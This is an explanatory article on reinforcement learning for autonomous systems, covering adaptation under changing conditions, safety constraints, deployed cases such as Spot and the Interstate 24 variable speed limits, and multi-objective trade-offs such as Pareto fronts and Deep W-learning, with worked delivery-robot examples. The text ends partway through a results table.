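# Multi-objective and multi-agent reinforcement learning in autonomous systems: safety when the environment changes

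## What does it mean for a learned policy to adapt?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a controller improves by trial and error. The controller acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and changes its behaviour to get higher scores later. Engineers use it for robots, drones, cars and some software services, often because nobody can write a good control rule by hand. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a controller must do well at several things at once, such as speed and energy use. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several controllers learn in the same surroundings. In all these cases, the controller usually learns under one set of conditions and works under another, and people say that it will "adapt" to the difference. That word covers several mechanisms with different risks.

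### States, actions and return

Most of the field describes the learning problem as a Markov decision process. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines it by five components: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A state describes the situation, such as a robot's position, speed and battery level. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

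Training looks for a policy with a high expected return. A University of Edinburgh lecture writes the discounted return from time t as

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

The second form matters for learning, because it lets an algorithm correct its estimate for one state using its estimate for the next.

In an invented example, a delivery robot at a junction can go down a short ramp, which takes one step, or around by a level path, which takes three. The reward is 10 for a delivery and −1 for each of the first two steps on the path. On dry ground, the robot tips over in 2% of its attempts at the ramp, which ends the run with a reward of −20. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2 for the path and, on average, 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 20 = 9.4 for the ramp, so the optimal policy always takes the ramp.

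The robot has to discover this. Suppose that its untrained policy picks each route half the time, which gives an average return of 7.8 from the junction. In one run it takes the ramp and gets 10, which is 2.2 above average. In the next it takes the path and gets 6.2, which is 1.6 below average. Dozens of runs later it tips over on the ramp, and its return is 27.8 below average. These differences estimate the *advantage* A of an action. The training algorithm raises the probability of actions with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. One fall greatly reduces the ramp's probability, but 49 good descents outweigh it (49 × 2.2 − 27.8 = 80), so the policy becomes more likely to choose the ramp.

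### How training changes a network

A table with one row per state would be enough for that junction, but a real robot takes in camera images or dozens of joint readings and almost never meets the same state twice. Deep reinforcement learning therefore uses a neural network to compute the action probabilities and usually an estimate of the return. Experience in one state then carries over to similar ones, but an update meant for one state also changes behaviour in others. Engineers also cannot tell from the weights what the network will do in a state unlike any it was trained on.

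Large updates are risky for that reason. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a method from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, keeps them small. The algorithm runs the current policy for a while, computes the advantages, makes several passes of gradient steps over that batch of experience, and then collects a new batch. For each recorded action, let ρ be its probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. PPO maximises the average of

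min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

where the clip holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2 if ε = 0.2. In the robot's case the ramp starts at a probability of 0.5. Once an update has brought it to 0.6, ρ is 1.2 and a further increase earns nothing until the next batch. The following rounds can take it to 0.72 and then to about 0.86. The minimum makes the clip one-sided: if an update has pushed a good action's probability *down*, the full loss still counts.

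Schulman and colleagues compared versions of the method on seven simulated robot tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. With a clip of ε = 0.2, the average score was 0.82. Without any clip or penalty, it was −0.39, worse than random, because training went very badly on one task.

PPO's clip discourages large policy changes but does not prevent them. OpenAI's tutorial page *Proximal Policy Optimization* notes that the clipped version of PPO has no constraint at all. An older method, trust region policy optimisation, solves a constrained problem at every update, which *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) calls highly inefficient. The clip also acts on action probabilities rather than outcomes, so a small change in the probability of driving down a ramp can still cause a large change in the number of accidents.

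### Why the training happens in a simulator

Each of those seven tasks took a million steps of experience, and Schulman and colleagues had chosen the tasks because they needed little computation. A robot that makes 100 decisions a second would need almost three hours of physical practice for a million steps. It would spend much of that time falling over, and unlike falls in a simulator, these could damage it. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), who taught a four-legged robot to walk in *RMA*, argue that learning complex behaviour directly in the real world requires unsafe exploration and too many samples. They add that on rocky ground even three to five minutes of walking data may be impractical to collect, because an unprepared robot falls often and damages itself.

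Kumar and colleagues name three sources of error in the simulator: the physical robot differs from its model, real terrain varies more than simulated terrain, and simulators handle contact forces and soft surfaces poorly. A common response is domain randomisation, in which the simulator randomly varies friction, mass and similar quantities so that the policy must work under many physical conditions.

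If rain makes the delivery robot tip over in 20% of its attempts at the ramp, the ramp's return falls to 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.0. The path returns 6.2, so the policy that was optimal in dry weather now takes the wrong route every time. In general, the ramp returns 10 − 30q, where q is the chance of tipping over, and the path becomes the better route once q exceeds about 0.13. At q = 1, the ramp returns −20 on every run. Dry-weather training does not limit how large q, and therefore the loss, can become. The network's estimate of the ramp's return stays at 9.4, so it does not reveal the change. A guarantee that q will never exceed 0.05 would keep the ramp's return at 8.5 or higher, but the policy cannot provide that guarantee because q depends on the campus and its weather.

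*RoboAda* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measured the same kind of loss in simulation. The study tested five frozen policies, whose weights no longer change, under physical changes that a camera cannot show, such as a 35-newton load. Across eleven such changes, the policies succeeded in only 27.8% of attempts on average. In one case, the robot arm planned a sensible motion, executed it exactly as in training, and dropped the box short of the basket. The policies were large pretrained models that turn images and instructions into movement, unlike the PPO controller above, so the result concerns frozen policies in general.

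### Three mechanisms called adaptation

A policy with fixed weights and no memory still responds to its surroundings. If a pedestrian steps in front of the delivery robot, the camera input changes and the robot brakes. Many people would call this reaction adaptive behaviour. But if the robot has no sensor for wet ground, the wet junction and the dry one produce the same input, and a reactive policy must treat them alike.

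A frozen policy with memory can do better. Suppose the wheels slip on the approach in 10% of dry runs and 60% of wet ones, and that wet and dry runs are equally likely. Before any slip, the average chance of tipping over is 11% and the ramp's expected return is 6.7, so the policy chooses the ramp. One slip raises the probability of wet ground to 0.30 / 0.35, or 86%. The ramp's expected return then drops to about 4.8, and the policy switches to the path without any change to its weights. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) writes such a policy as π(a | o, C), where o is the current observation and C is a record of past interaction. It notes that a network need not represent the probabilities explicitly, as long as its computation has the same effect.

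Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA) is an early real-world case. In simulation, an encoder compresses the true values of friction, payload and other hidden quantities from 17 numbers to 8, and one network learns to walk using those 8 numbers. A second network learns to estimate them from the last half-second of states and actions, which is possible because the load and the ground affect how far a joint moves when commanded. Both networks then run unchanged on the robot. Kumar and colleagues report no failures in trials on sand, mud and tall grass, and 70% success on steps down a hiking trail.

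*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025), from the robotics company Skild AI, lengthened the controller's memory from fractions of a second to many seconds and trained the controller with PPO on randomly generated robots. The controller kept walking after the researchers locked one of the robot's knees, which training had never included. On ten unfamiliar robots in simulation, it scored 0.96 out of 1 for progress towards a goal, compared with 0.37 for an older type of memory network. It also uses its memory of earlier falls to do better on later attempts, but this requires the robot to fall first.

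The memory can also be kept outside the policy. RoboAda leaves the policy frozen and adds a component that compares commanded with actual motion, weighs the hypothesis that nothing has changed against two alternatives, and corrects the next commands accordingly. Zhang and colleagues report that average success under the eleven hidden changes rose from 27.8% to 62.9%, again only in simulation.

In continual learning, by contrast, the weights keep changing after deployment. The update has the form θ′ = θ − α∇L, where θ is the weights, L is a loss computed from new experience and α is the step size. The method in *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) updates a learned model of the robot's dynamics after deployment and then retrains the policy inside that model, with 2,048 policy updates for each real step. It also adds a little random noise to the robot's actions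 to collect data about the altered physics for the model. If the delivery robot learned only from its own returns, it would have to tip over on the wet ramp some number of times before the updates led it to choose the path. Continual learning can also erase skills that the robot still needs.

The distinction matters for testing because continual learning soon changes the network, so the one in service is no longer the one that engineers tested. A frozen policy's network stays the same, but if the policy has memory, it may act on a history that no test included.

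### What can change

Rain and hidden loads change the *dynamics*, meaning the transition probabilities. The *observations* can also change while the dynamics stay the same, for example when dirt covers a lens or a technician remounts a sensor at a different angle.

*Other agents* can change as well. If a second company's robots stop giving way at a doorway after a software update, the delivery robot's moves lead to different results even though the building has not changed. *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states more generally that new policies in teammates or opponents make the effective dynamics non-stationary for any individual agent.

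Finally, the *objectives* can change, for instance when quiet starts to matter more than speed on the campus after ten at night. A policy and its return estimates may then no longer be the best available, as *Adapting the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Changing Action Spaces* (2026) observes for changes in the reward and in the set of possible actions. Researchers classify these changes differently. Run and Ding list eight sources of change, including the meaning of actions and the available resources, but do not cover multi-agent adaptation.

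An environment is non-stationary if its dynamics, rewards or other agents change over time; Run and Ding's broader definition also includes changes to the observations. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a policy meets in training and those it meets in deployment. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. A simulator with the wrong friction value produces a distribution shift even if the real floor never changes. A campus that is wet on some days and dry on others is non-stationary, but if training covered both conditions, there may be no distribution shift. If the state includes wetness, the campus can also be described as an ordinary Markov decision process, though this helps only if the robot can observe or infer the wetness.

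A learned policy cannot always adapt. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) considers a component fault that leaves behaviour under the current policy statistically identical to normal operation. For example, a delivery robot that never reverses would show no sign of a broken reverse gear until it had to back up. Neither memory nor further learning from routine runs would reveal the fault, so someone has to test for it deliberately.

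### What "safe" means

A policy can earn a high average reward and still be unsafe. The dry ramp is the optimal route by a wide margin, but the robot tips over on it once in fifty runs. If the operator tolerates only one fall in a thousand, the optimal policy is unsafe. A larger penalty for falling could in principle fix this, but it would have to exceed 180 before the path had the higher average reward, and the right penalty depends on q, which changes with the weather. The alternative is to count falls separately and set a limit on them, which gives a constrained Markov decision process.

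Kushwaha and colleagues define the goal of safe reinforcement learning as maximising performance while satisfying safety constraints during training and deployment. A system is safe with respect to a list of specified harms if it keeps those harms within stated limits while it learns and while it works. If the list includes only tipping over, a robot can meet this definition while blocking a fire exit. Behaviour during adaptation also matters. Run and Ding point out that two agents can have similar average returns even if one recovers immediately after each change and the other fails catastrophically, then does well until the next change.

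It also matters whether a limit applies on average or at every step. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot's motor torque, where a single excess can cause irreversible damage, so keeping the average torque within the limit is not enough. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) call even transient violations during adaptation unacceptable, but in their experiments the limits hold only in expectation, and the agent is told whenever conditions change. Both choices are reasonable for a first study, but a robot working outdoors is not told when rain changes its conditions.

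## Which autonomous systems use reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning controls walking robots, motorway signs and some online services in regular use, but much of the published work has been tested only in simulation. Coursey and colleagues note that researchers typically develop and test these controllers in simulation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) found few production systems, because many papers labelled "real-world" report results only from simulators or replayed historical data.

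Two typical studies apply reinforcement learning to warehouses, both only in simulation. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Tote Allocation in Human-Robot Collaborative Fulfillment Centers* (2026) balances several objectives when assigning bins of stock to people and robots, using a simulator that omits low-level physical detail. *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss* (Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos, 2026) coordinates groups of robots that lose contact with one another.

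*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2024) grades this kind of evidence from level 0, simulation only, through laboratory tests and tests in working conditions, to level 5, a commercial product. The scale doesn't account for how long a method ran, so a week in one warehouse and a year and a half on one motorway could both count as level 3, "confined real-world operational conditions". The longer run is much better evidence about rare accidents. A simpler division into simulation, field trial and regular operation is enough for the five systems below.

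### A walking robot

Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, inspects factories and mines. Its older controller used model predictive control, which predicts the robot's motion with a physical model and optimises the next movements. The controller computed dozens of candidate step sequences in under a millisecond and used a scoring function to choose one. According to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, Spot fell only once in hundreds of hours, but changing the scoring function to prevent one kind of fall could make the robot perform worse in other situations.

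*Perceptive Mixed-Integer Footstep Control for Underactuated Bipedal Walking on Rough Terrain* (2025) describes a control system for legged robots in which reinforcement learning handles high-level decisions, such as gait and foot placement, while model predictive control generates and stabilises the body motion. Engineers trained the learned policy in over a million simulations with random stair sizes, ground friction and roughness. The reward has terms for following navigation commands, staying upright and avoiding collisions.

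Before release, Boston Dynamics ran the policy on its own test robots, which together walk more than 2,000 hours a week. When a robot fell and engineers could reproduce the fall in the simulator, they added it to the training or test scenarios and retrained the policy. Customers then received the new policy in a software update. The company reports that Spot is now less likely to fall, but gives no fall rate to compare with the old controller's.

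*High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (2025) describes a hardware trial in which a research policy drove the same robot at over 5.2 metres per second, more than triple the default controller's top speed. The trial shows how fast the robot can run under a learned policy, but it gives little evidence of how often such a policy would fall in a customer's factory.

### Speed limits on a motorway

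The best-documented multi-agent case is on Interstate 24 near Nashville, where 67 overhead gantries display variable speed limits along 17 miles of road. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit*, made each gantry an agent. Every 30 seconds, each agent receives the speed and occupancy (how much of the time vehicles cover the sensor) measured at its own sensor and at the next agent's sensor upstream, along with the limit planned for the next gantry downstream. It then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles per hour. All 67 agents use the same network weights.

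The reward is a weighted sum of three terms. One penalises high speed limits in congested traffic, another encourages a smooth reduction in speed before the back of a queue, and the third encourages high limits when the road is clear. Zhang and colleagues trained eight agents on a simulated seven-mile stretch, using a multi-agent version of PPO, and then tested the policy with 34 agents on a simulated copy of the westbound road. Next they fed it live sensor data without letting it change the signs. The policy began controlling the signs on 8 March 2024.

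Ordinary code limits which speeds the policy can display. As drivers approach a queue, the speed limit may not drop by more than 10 miles per hour from one sign to the next. The policy therefore chooses limits one gantry at a time, starting furthest downstream, and a mask removes the illegal options. If the next sign downstream will show 30, only 30 and 40 remain. Three further checks bring extreme limits closer to the actual traffic speed, enforce the legal maximum, and remove isolated peaks, so that 30, 60, 50 becomes 30, 50, 50.

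Zhang and colleagues report that the policy's decisions take effect without correction up to 98% of the time, excluding gantries where the legal maximum is below 70. With every gantry included, the share is 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. Most of that difference is harmless, since the policy selects 70 on an empty road and the check lowers it. But even without the low-limit gantries, the checks changed about 7% of westbound decisions and 13.5% of eastbound ones at peak times, when queues form and a bad limit could do harm. These figures also don't count cases where the policy would otherwise have selected an illegal option but the mask had already removed it.

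The learned policy correctly warned drivers of slow traffic ahead 88.6% of the time, a 14% improvement over the rule-based system previously used on the road, and responded to unexpected congestion with 75% less delay than that system.

The crash figures are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues report a preliminary 26% reduction in the crash rate, while the US Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) reports 14% fewer crashes, based on a year and a half of data. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* also gives a 14% reduction when the system is in control, against a 12% increase when it is inactive. These comparisons are with periods without variable limits, and a simple rule that lowered the limit before a queue might have prevented many of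 the same crashes. A second entry by the US Department of Transportation (2026) lists lane-control signs, message signs, upgraded traffic signals and new cameras in the same project, any of which could have helped. Before the results came out, Oliver Carsten of the University of Leeds said in Government Technology's *Study Uses AI to Set Speed Limits on Tennessee Freeway* that nobody could judge the net effect without more data. The data published since then still do not show how much the learning contributed.

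### A week in a warehouse

In *SOAR*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used one policy to direct 198 robots in an e-commerce warehouse that uses equipment from Geekplus, a robotics company. The robots carry whole shelves to workstations, where people pick out the items. Whenever a robot becomes free, lifts a shelf or finishes at a workstation, the policy chooses where that robot goes next. Its inputs are the locations of the robots and shelves and how useful each shelf would be for the waiting orders.

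The software calculates this usefulness for each combination of order, shelf and workstation by dividing the number of needed items on the shelf by its distance to the workstation. A shelf with three needed items 30 squares away scores 0.1, and one with two items 10 squares away scores 0.2. The software adds up the scores of each shelf's best matches but does not commit an order to a shelf until a robot picks the shelf up, so it can still switch to better combinations as new orders arrive.

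The objective is to finish all the work as early as possible. Only the busiest robot determines the finishing time, so a reward based on that time alone would give the policy no feedback about the others. Tang and colleagues instead used a smoothed measure of all the robots' working times, which gives the most weight to the busiest, and trained the policy with PPO in simulation. The objective does not cover collisions. A conventional planner finds a collision-free path to whichever destination the policy chooses, so a bad choice wastes a journey but should not cause a crash.

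In a seven-day field test, the policy ran the real warehouse while the alternatives, including the warehouse's usual scheduling rules, handled the same orders in a detailed simulation. Tang and colleagues report 3.85% more shelves per workstation per hour and 2.81% less travel than the usual rules, but both figures compare simulated runs. Comparing the physical run with the simulated rules gives improvements of 3.5% and 1.4%. This comparison is reasonable, since the simulation predicted the policy's real throughput to within half a percent. However, the simulation's accuracy for the usual rules is unknown because they did not run in the real warehouse that week.

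### Two services that keep learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, describe two commercial systems whose policies change while in use. One is Lyft's method for matching riders with drivers, introduced in 2021. Each match moves a driver across the city, which changes the matches possible later. The system updates its estimates of the long-run value of matches as rides take place. Behdin and colleagues cite more than $30 million in additional yearly revenue. Before the worldwide launch, Lyft alternated between the old and new methods in live operation to measure the difference. Its engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

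The other is Cursor Tab, a language-model product that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its learning algorithm needs programmers' reactions to the current model, because reactions to an older one give inaccurate updates. The company therefore releases a model, collects reactions, trains on them and releases the next model, a cycle that takes one and a half to two hours. Behdin and colleagues report 21% fewer suggestions and a 28% higher acceptance rate.

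| System | What the policy observes and controls | Objectives | Other learning agents | Training | Do the weights change in service? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spot | Robot's state and navigation commands; gait and foot placement | Follow commands, stay upright, avoid bumps | None | Simulation, including recreated falls | Only through software updates | Regular operation |
| Interstate 24 | Nearby traffic and the next sign; speed limit | Match congestion, slow traffic smoothly, keep it moving | 66 other gantries with the same policy | Simulation | No learning described; engineers issue new releases | Regular operation |
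| Geekplus warehouse | Robots, shelves and orders; each robot's destination | Finish all work early | None; one policy directs every robot | Simulation | No learning described | Seven-day field trial |
| Lyft | Riders and drivers; who serves whom | Long-run value of matches | None described | Results of live matches | Yes, continually | Regular operation |
| Cursor Tab | Programmer's code; suggested edit | Suggestions that users accept | None described | Users' responses | Yes, every 1.5–2 hours | Regular operation |

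### Frozen policies inside conventional software

All three physical systems in the table use policies trained in simulation, surrounded by older kinds of software, and no one describes the weights as being updated during operation. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* found the same arrangement in production systems generally, with the learned part making a narrow set of decisions and modestly improving an existing controller or optimiser. This arrangement makes the operating record hard to use as evidence about safety. The eighteen months of motorway operation, for example, involved a policy, a mask and three checks working together, so we can't infer from them what the policy would have done alone.

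I know of no census of systems that keep learning in service, and companies have no duty to publish this information. *Position* gives a useful indication of how rare they are. It argues that deployed systems should keep learning, so Behdin and colleagues had every reason to collect examples, and they found two, both software services. They also list policies that controlled stratospheric balloons and tokamaks (experimental fusion reactors), all frozen before use. They suggest that these deployments were brief, or that the conditions were stable or easy to simulate.

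Lyft and Cursor also have unusually good conditions for learning. Feedback is plentiful, and a programmer loses only a moment to an unwanted suggestion, whereas a robot's fall provides one data point and may require repairs. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026) notes that many systems cannot gather enough exploratory experience to learn only while they work. It distinguishes learning within a deployment from the analysis and redesign between deployments. Spot's policy is updated between deployments, which is slower, and people decide when a new one is ready.

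The boundary is less sharp than it looks in the table, because Cursor also puts out a series of releases, just much faster. Behdin and colleagues accept that periodic retraining can count as continual learning if the system itself triggers it. The practical difference for safety is how much testing fits between versions. Boston Dynamics ran thousands of hours of simulated and physical tests, which a two-hour cycle leaves no time for.

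Robots can also pool experience between releases. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) used data from 96 robots to improve policies for tasks such as folding clothes and packing phones. It then tested the policies on two robots that had contributed no data, with 120 autonomous trials per task. This checks whether an updated policy still works despite small differences between robots of the same model, which matters when a whole fleet gets the same policy. It doesn't check whether the policy still works when the environment changes.

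Jin, Du and colleagues (2025) write in *A Comprehensive Survey on Multi-Agent Cooperative Decision-Making Applications* that learned methods adapt to new strategies "on the fly". Such claims do not apply to every learned system. The Interstate 24 agents respond to each new queue, but through a fixed rule. If drivers gradually stopped obeying the signs, the rule would stay the same until engineers replaced it.

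Some systems are easily mistaken for examples of reinforcement learning. *DeepFleet* (2025) presents large neural networks for coordinating fleets like Amazon's, which has hundreds of thousands of warehouse robots. The networks learn by predicting how robots will move, and reinforcement learning is only one of several ways Amazon might later adapt them.

A commercial robotaxi service shows that the whole driving system works to some standard, but not whether reinforcement learning trained the part that chooses manoeuvres, helped to build the test traffic, or played no role. To establish this, a company would have to publish what the learned component controls in its cars and which other software can overrule it. A company paper about a policy that drives well in simulation would not be enough, because the cars on the road may run different software.

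## How does a system learn to balance several objectives?

Engineers often combine several objectives in a weighted sum before training begins, as they did on Interstate 24. To set the weights, they usually train a policy, watch how it behaves, adjust the weights and train again.

*A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2022) gives several reasons to keep the objectives separate rather than combine them into one reward. Engineers who set the weights by trial and error test only a few of the possible weighted sums, so an acceptable policy may be far from the best one. An early study of a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly, got acceptable results from a single hand-made reward, but a later study found better policies by trying several ways of weighing the two aims. Choosing the weights also leaves engineers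 to make a decision that may belong to someone else, such as the government that must balance irrigation against flood risk at a reservoir.

A single number also hides the reasons for a decision. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase. A system with a single reward might show only that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. A system with separate rewards could show that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of hitting the family dog by 0.5%. The owner could then argue that the estimate was wrong, or that a gentle bump to the dog mattered less than the vase.

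### Rewards as vectors

A multi-objective Markov decision process differs from the ordinary kind only in its reward, which is a vector with one number for each objective. The return is then a vector too. The delivery robot might receive one number for speed and another for quiet. Suppose its engineers have three policies to choose from, with these returns for speed and quiet on every run:

- a fast policy returns (10, 0)
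- a moderate policy returns (4, 4)
- a quiet policy returns (0, 10)

One result *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. For example, the moderate policy would dominate a policy that returned (3, 4). None of the three policies dominates another, so all three belong to the Pareto front, the set of results that no available alternative dominates.

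The front narrows the options, but choosing among them requires a utility function u, which turns each vector into one number. Researchers usually assume only that a gain on one objective, with no loss on the others, never lowers the utility. Many preferences satisfy this assumption, and they can lead to different choices from the same front.

### The compromise that no weighted sum selects

The simplest utility function is the weighted sum

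u = w × speed + (1 − w) × quiet

where w lies between 0 and 1. The fast policy scores 10w, the quiet policy scores 10(1 − w), and the moderate policy scores 4 whatever the value of w. Either w or 1 − w must be at least 0.5, so one of the extreme policies always scores 5 or more. No choice of weights ever selects the moderate policy.

A weighted sum never selects the moderate policy, because its returns of (4, 4) fall short of the straight line joining (10, 0) to (0, 10). An engineer who tuned w by hand would see the robot switch directly from quiet to fast as w passed 0.5, and might wrongly conclude that no compromise exists. If the moderate policy returned (6, 6), which lies beyond the line, a weighted sum would select it for any w between 0.4 and 0.6.

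*Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026) gives a similar example for a traffic signal. One setting delays each vehicle by 10 minutes and has a safety score of 9, and another delays it by 8 minutes and scores 7. A third setting, with a 9-minute delay and a score of 7.5, is on the Pareto front because neither of the others dominates it. But using each of the first two settings half the time gives the same 9-minute delay on average and a higher average score of 8. The *convex coverage set*, which keeps only the results needed to have a best option for every possible weighted sum, therefore leaves out the third setting.

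This omission matters if such a mixture is not an acceptable substitute. The mixture may well be acceptable for average traffic delay, but with the delivery robot, students would sometimes have silence and sometimes a robot at full speed under their windows. Röpke also notes that people's real preferences are often non-linear, citing research on how travellers balance time, cost and comfort, and how farmers balance profit against risk and debt.

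### Average results and individual runs

If the campus wants both objectives served, it can take the smaller of the two numbers as the utility. The fast policy and the quiet policy then each have a utility of 0, and the moderate policy has a utility of 4. A fourth option is to flip a coin before each run to choose between the fast policy and the quiet one. Its utility depends on whether the campus applies the utility function to the average result or to each run.

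| Policy | Result of a run | Average result | Utility of the average | Average of each run's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 |
| Quiet | (0, 10) | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | (10, 0) or (0, 10) | (5, 5) | 5 | 0 |

The two calculations correspond to two criteria. If G is the vector of returns from a run and E is the average over runs, then

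scalarised expected return = u(E[G])

expected scalarised return = E[u(G)]

The coin flip is better under the first criterion, and the moderate policy is better under the second. The two criteria always agree when the utility is a weighted sum, so the choice between them can matter only when the utility is non-linear.

Hayes and colleagues illustrate the choice with a commuter. If the employer is flexible, an early arrival on one day can make up for a late one on another, so the average matters. If the employer fines every late arrival, the commuter must be on time every day. Individual outcomes also matter for a patient who will have a treatment only once, and for a town below a dam. In the dam example, Hayes and colleagues rule out any policy with a random chance of opening the gates and draining the reservoir, even if its other outcomes are optimal.

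The expected scalarised return therefore suits a harm that good results on other runs cannot repair. But because it is still an average, a policy that returns (10, 10) on 99% of runs and (0, 0) on the rest scores 9.9, well above the moderate policy's 4. If (0, 0) stands for a flood, the flood needs a very large penalty or a separate limit on its frequency, as with the delivery robot's falls.

### Fixed and adjustable preferences

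If the designers know the utility function and do not expect it to change, they need only one policy. If the utility is a weighted sum, they can add up the weighted rewards and use PPO or any other single-objective method. A non-linear utility is harder, because these methods usually estimate a return by adding the next reward to the estimated return from the next state. Suppose the utility is the smaller of two totals, and one step gives (10, 0) and the next gives (0, 10). The total is (10, 10), so the utility is 10, but taking the smaller number at each step and then adding gives 0. Some algorithms avoid this error by applying the utility function to the whole return at the end of a run.

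If preferences are unknown or likely to change, engineers can train a set of policies and let the user pick one. *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2016) was an early deep-learning version of this approach. Its algorithm solves a sequence of single-objective problems, each weighting the objectives differently, and keeps a network for each useful policy it finds. For the delivery robot, such a search could begin with all the weight on speed, then all on quiet, and then try w = 0.5, where both resulting policies score 5. No other policy scores higher there, so the search would stop without keeping the moderate policy. Methods that look for the whole Pareto front would keep it, but the front can be very large and require a lot of computation.

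A third approach is to train one network that receives the preference weights as an input. These weights express the importance of each objective and are separate from the weights inside the network. *PCHC* (2026) describes this method for a humanoid robot. During training, the algorithm draws preference weights at random and adds them to the robot's observations. Separate networks estimate the return on each objective, the algorithm combines the resulting advantages according to the preference weights, and PPO updates the policy. Because training covers many preferences, a user can later change the preference weights without retraining the network, even in the middle of a run, as *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) points out. Randomised reward weights can also give simulated cars different driving styles.

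*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance* (2025) tested one such policy on a humanoid that must follow speed commands but also yield when pushed. The study tried 21 settings, from full weight on yielding to full weight on following commands. The robot's behaviour changed smoothly across these settings, and it never fell. With full weight on commands, it followed them about as accurately as the baseline policy.

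This approach suits a campus where quiet matters more after ten at night. The operator can change the preference weights at ten o'clock without changing the network that engineers tested. As Hayes and colleagues observe, a system that had to learn the new priority while in service would behave worse than necessary while it learned. But adjusting the weights does not help when the dynamics change. If training covered only dry ground, the policy will handle the wet ramp badly whatever the weights are.

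Weighted sums can also still miss some Pareto-optimal trade-offs. *PROMO* (2026), a study of four-legged robots, describes its single policy as an approximation of the *supported* Pareto front, the part that weighted sums can reach. It also raises the question of whether learning a broad range of trade-offs makes preferences useful as controls once a robot is in service. They would be poor controls for the delivery robot, because raising the weight on speed from 0.6 to 0.9 would change nothing, while raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 would switch the robot from quiet operation to full speed. The humanoid's smooth response is encouraging, but it depends on which trade-offs the task allows, so it has to be checked for each new task.

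Changes of preference during a run need their own tests, because a robot that is stable at two settings may not be stable while it switches between them. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a second network to choose the preference weights for a frozen policy as the robot moves. To avoid unstable switching, this network updates the preferences less often than the policy chooses movements, and its training penalises the squared change between successive sets of preferences. The penalty is larger when the robot is stable and smaller when its commands or posture change quickly, so that the robot can still respond in time. Because a learned network sets the priorities, this design moves the decision even further from the people whom Hayes and colleagues want to make it.

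### Letting the objectives compete

Deep W-learning balances objectives without assigning them weights. Rosero, Cardozo and Dusparic (2024), in *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Optimisation in Autonomous Systems*, give each objective its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the return from each available action. In each state, every objective's network selects the action it rates highest. A second network for each objective estimates a W-value, which represents how much that objective would lose if the system took another objective's selected action instead. The system takes the selected action with the highest W-value.

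The system learns the W-values from experience. Suppose the speed network predicts a return of 8, but the system follows the quiet network's proposal, and the reward plus the estimated future return comes to 7. The speed objective's W-value for that state moves towards the difference, 1. If the quiet network predicts 9 but gets only 4 when the system follows the speed network's proposal, the quiet objective's W-value moves towards 5. The system will then follow the quiet network's proposal in that state, though it may follow the speed network's in others.

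Rosero and colleagues tested the method on the Emergent Web Server, research software that can swap its own components while running. The system chose among 42 configurations to reduce both response time, measured over three-second windows, and configuration cost. The server had no cost measure, so they generated costs at random and set up cases in which cost conflicted with speed. They compared Deep W-learning with an ordinary deep Q-network and with a simple ε-greedy method, which mostly repeats the best configuration found so far and occasionally tries another. Both alternatives used the sum of the two rewards. The table gives averages for the last hundred steps over eight runs. Lower numbers are better, and the last column is the sum of the first two.

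| Method | Response time | Cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep W-learning | 0.236 ± 0.120 | 0.168 ± 0.142 | 0.404 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.248 ± 0.041 | 0.139 ± 0.019 | 0.387 |
| ε-greedy | 0.252 ± 0.055 | 0.119 ± 0.000 | 0.371 |

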